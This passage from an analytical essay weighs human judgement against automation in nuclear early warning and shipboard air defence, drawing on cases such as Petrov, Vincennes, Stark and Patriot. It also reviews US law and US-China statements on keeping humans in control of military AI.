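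Programmers could also have automated some of Petrov's reasons for doubting the alert. Chatham House accepts that software could take the number of missiles into account. After June 1980, NORAD's programmers automated a similar check, comparing outgoing warnings with the data behind them. Petrov's suspicion of the alert's high reliability rating would have been harder to automate, because it came from his knowledge of weaknesses that the software's own checks were less able to detect.

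A veto is also useful only if the person on duty will use it. Chatham House quotes Bruce Blair's view that Petrov "had not been trained and conditioned" to accept computers' assessments as final. If his colleagues had been, a rule letting them refuse a warning might have changed little. Chatham House therefore recommends that commanders encourage duty officers to think creatively about their equipment and its limits. It also sees value in involving people with scientific or civilian backgrounds, but acknowledges that more opinions could slow an urgent decision. Training officers to question their equipment is more practical because it happens before the alarm.

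Better technology could make officers less willing to doubt it, and so lead them to accept more false alarms. Podvig lists the poor reliability of Soviet warning systems among the factors that reduced nuclear danger, because operators knew about it and tended to interpret strange signals as malfunctions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a crude system gives one false alarm a year and its operators wrongly accept 1 per cent of them. They would accept one every hundred years on average. A system ten times as reliable would give a false alarm every ten years, but if its operators trusted it enough to accept 20 per cent, they would accept one every fifty years, twice as often as with the crude system.

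### The argument from the shootdowns

The *Vincennes* shootdown is the best case for trusting machines more. Fogarty found that Captain Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on what the ship's computers recorded.

A computer in charge might not have spared the airliner. Aegis had not identified the aircraft, so someone would have had to write rules for acting on the data. Under the standing orders of the time, every track from Iran was "assumed enemy". Software that followed those orders would have given the airliner the same label, and its radio warnings would also have gone unanswered. Better rules might have protected an aircraft that was climbing along an air route and transmitting an airliner's code, but commanders could have given the crew the same rules.

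The case better supports using machines to check people. Before allowing a shot, a console could warn the captain that an aircraft his crew had reported as descending was climbing. Reading the warning would take only seconds, but he would need to be able to override it, since an attacker can imitate an airliner.

Iran Air 655 is also the only one of the six mistaken shootdowns compared earlier in which the equipment gave entirely correct information. People made serious mistakes in most of the other five too, but a machine acting alone on the same data would often have started from the same error.

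The *Stark* case supports a different criticism, that people can fail to act. The ship's crew never used its defences, some of which could have worked automatically.

### How crews and automatic defences divide the work

Some attacks leave too little time for a person to approve each shot. A ship's radar cannot detect a missile flying just above the sea until the missile comes over the horizon. The distance at which this happens, in kilometres, is roughly 4.1 × (√*a* + √*m*), where *a* is the height of the antenna and *m* the height of the missile, both in metres. For an antenna at 20 metres and a missile at 4 metres, it is about 27 km. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, would cover that distance in about 90 seconds. One travelling three times as fast would cover it in about 30 seconds.

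A gun with a range of 2 km would have the slower missile within range for less than seven seconds and the faster one for about two. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many American warships, is designed for this last stage. In automatic mode, it finds, tracks and fires at objects whose speed and course suggest a threat, unless an operator orders it to hold fire. The crew's main decision is whether to switch that mode on.

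The crew of the *Stark* had left its Phalanx gun on standby. After their radar detected the fighter, they had eleven minutes to take the gun off standby. They would probably also have had to turn the ship, because its superstructure blocked the gun's view of the missiles. Nobody could have approved each burst of fire in the final seconds, but the crew had plenty of time to prepare the gun beforehand.

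Aegis crews have more choices. According to Scharre, officers write rules in advance for the kinds of track the system may engage, then choose how much it may do by itself. In its most automatic setting, the ship fires at any track that meets the rules unless someone intervenes. The crew can block all firing with a key.

Patriot also has an automatic mode, but the 2003 shootdowns suggest that the power to stop a launch can be of little use. The crew that shot down the Tornado had no good evidence that their computer was wrong, and in the F/A-18 case, by Hawley's account, the officer in charge was not thinking about the automatic mode. To stop a mistaken launch, an operator needs time, a reason to doubt the machine and an accurate idea of what it will do next.

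Commanders who allow automatic fire judge a whole class of tracks before any of them appears. They can consider how many missiles the enemy is likely to fire and how many friendly or civilian aircraft will be nearby. They can decide more calmly than Rogers could, and they can change the decision when conditions change. But if their rules are too broad, the system can repeat the same mistake with every track that fits them.

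US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires special review by senior officials of some autonomous weapons before development and use. It exempts human-supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against attacks that are very fast or involve many missiles at once. The exemption reflects the argument that people may have too little time to respond, but it does not settle whether a particular crew should turn on automatic mode near an airport.

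### When minutes become seconds

A person who must approve each shot will stop some mistaken ones, but will also let some real missiles through by hesitating or deciding too late. Let *f* be the number of false targets the machine would engage for every real missile, *s* the share of those mistaken shots that the person stops, and *m* the share of real missiles that get through because of the approval step. If a mistaken shot and a missed missile do equal harm, requiring approval is better when

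*f* × *s* > *m*, or *f* > *m*/*s*.

The percentages in this table are invented. They assume that people with less time catch fewer errors and miss more attacks.

| Time to decide | Mistaken shots stopped (*s*) | Real missiles let through (*m*) | Approval is better if false targets exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several minutes | 80% | 2% | 1 for every 40 real missiles |
| One minute | 50% | 10% | 1 for every 5 |
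| Ten seconds | 10% | 50% | 5 for every 1 |

In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries engaged one false ballistic missile for every nine real ones. On these figures, crews should have approved each shot when they had several minutes and left the system in automatic mode when they had only one. But the only target the batteries engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado, so automatic fire at that type of target had little justification in Iraq, however short the time. Narrower classification criteria would have helped more than an approval step, because the crew had few ways to discover that the computer had misclassified the aircraft.

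The calculation also changes near an air route, because shooting down an airliner could do about eight times as much harm as missing a missile, judging by the deaths on Iran Air 655 and the *Stark*. With ten seconds to decide, requiring human approval would be better once there were about two false targets for every three real missiles. It would still be a poor safeguard, since the person would stop only one mistaken shot in ten. Closing the air route or moving the ship would protect an airliner much better.

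The historical cases provide less support for a last-second human veto than for checks that take a minute or more.

| Case | Time people had | What they could have done with ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| NORAD simulation, 1979 | About a minute to find the contradictions | Probably not compare the sensors; software could have |
| Petrov, 1983 | Less than five minutes before he reported | See one launch, but not check the software or wait for a full count |
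| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Perhaps eight to ten minutes of tracking | Little except wait |
| USS *Stark*, 1987 | Eleven minutes after radar detection | Rely on defences already switched on |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Almost four minutes | Glance at the altitude, but not work out the trend |
| Tornado, 2003 | About a minute | Send an IFF query |
| Flight 752, 2020 | 43 seconds from classification to launch | Not get permission from the coordination centre |

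A nuclear launch does not have to follow this table, because governments can choose to wait. A ship's crew must decide before an incoming missile arrives, but a state whose weapons can survive an attack does not have to fire before the first explosion. One Soviet document that Podvig describes assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile missile launchers would survive an American attack. Those launchers could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. On that assumption, Soviet leaders were under little pressure to use their missiles before losing them.

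The Soviet Union never adopted an automatic retaliation mode. Under one proposal for it, Podvig writes, officials would have activated the mode in a period of threat and told the adversary, presumably to discourage an attack on the leadership. The mode would have retaliated only after nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership, so Petrov's false alarm alone could not have triggered it. This would have made it safer against sensor errors than a human president who launched on warning, but it would also have removed anyone's chance to decide that retaliation was pointless or that an explosion had been an accident.

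These cases support automatic fire at missiles close to a ship or base much better than they support an automatic nuclear response. There may be no alternative to automatic fire when a missile is already approaching a ship, but waiting would usually expose a false nuclear alarm.

### American law and policy

American governments have made several commitments about nuclear decisions, which cover different parts of the process. The policy in force since at least 2022 keeps a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president's decision and to carrying it out. The commitment on informing matters because duty officers, rather than presidents, stopped the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

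In December 2024 the U.S. Congress set out a narrower principle in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence policy law, declaring that the use of AI should not compromise "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear weapons. That protects the steps after a president has decided. The section also covers weapons and the validation of orders, but it does not require a person to assess a warning. Congress also described AI as an opportunity to strengthen the security of early-warning networks. Letting a machine judge whether an attack was real could comply with this wording, although it would be harder to reconcile with the broader 2022 policy.

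The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a firmer rule in June 2026. The committee's draft would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee's draft would not. The quoted prohibition also does not mention attack warning, so a president could make the launch decision personally and still rely on mistaken information about an attack from an automated system.

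For other weapons, the committee wants to "maximize uses" of autonomy while keeping people responsible. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to give them adequate monitoring data. The existing directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the Arms Control Association notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition.

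The Patriot crews already had some power to intervene, so requiring it would have added little. Better monitoring data might have helped more, particularly if it had made it obvious that the batteries were in automatic mode. The draft would also require records of how a system selected its targets, and a central collection of failures and near misses. Fogarty could correct the *Vincennes* crew's memories only because Aegis had recorded the engagement. A collection of near misses would let researchers study encounters that investigations now mention in a single sentence or not at all.

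Testing might be harder to secure. The committee would have a Pentagon office test these systems in realistic conditions, but the department had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The draft was also some way from becoming law. When Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the House and Senate bills in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate version had passed only the committee.

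### The United States and China

When President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. This was a political statement, not a treaty, and it did not define "human control" or mention early warning.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement on military decisions in two ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. He also said that both sides agreed that no "major military operation" should begin without human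 involvement.

The difference matters for air defence. A Phalanx firing automatically might breach the first version, depending on whether switching it on counts as human involvement and whether its software counts as "SI". It would probably not breach the second, because shooting at one missile would hardly count as a major operation.

Both versions also call only for human involvement. People were involved when Soviet forces shot down Korean Air Lines 007, when the *Vincennes* fired at Iran Air 655 and when an Iranian operator destroyed Flight 752. A useful commitment would have to specify what information the person has, how much time they have to decide, and whether anyone else can correct a mistake.

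China's account was more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The report did not mention military or nuclear decisions, or any response from Trump on AI. Bessent may have described a private understanding that China chose not to publicise, but Xinhua's report does not confirm this.

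*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI that week (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Even a detailed agreement would be difficult to verify, because an air-defence battery can look the same from outside in automatic and semi-automatic mode.

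In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Chatham House similarly argues from the events of 1983 that states need reliable ways to exchange information when relations are at their worst. Norway's undelivered notice of 1995 suggests that a message between capitals must also reach the officers watching the screens.
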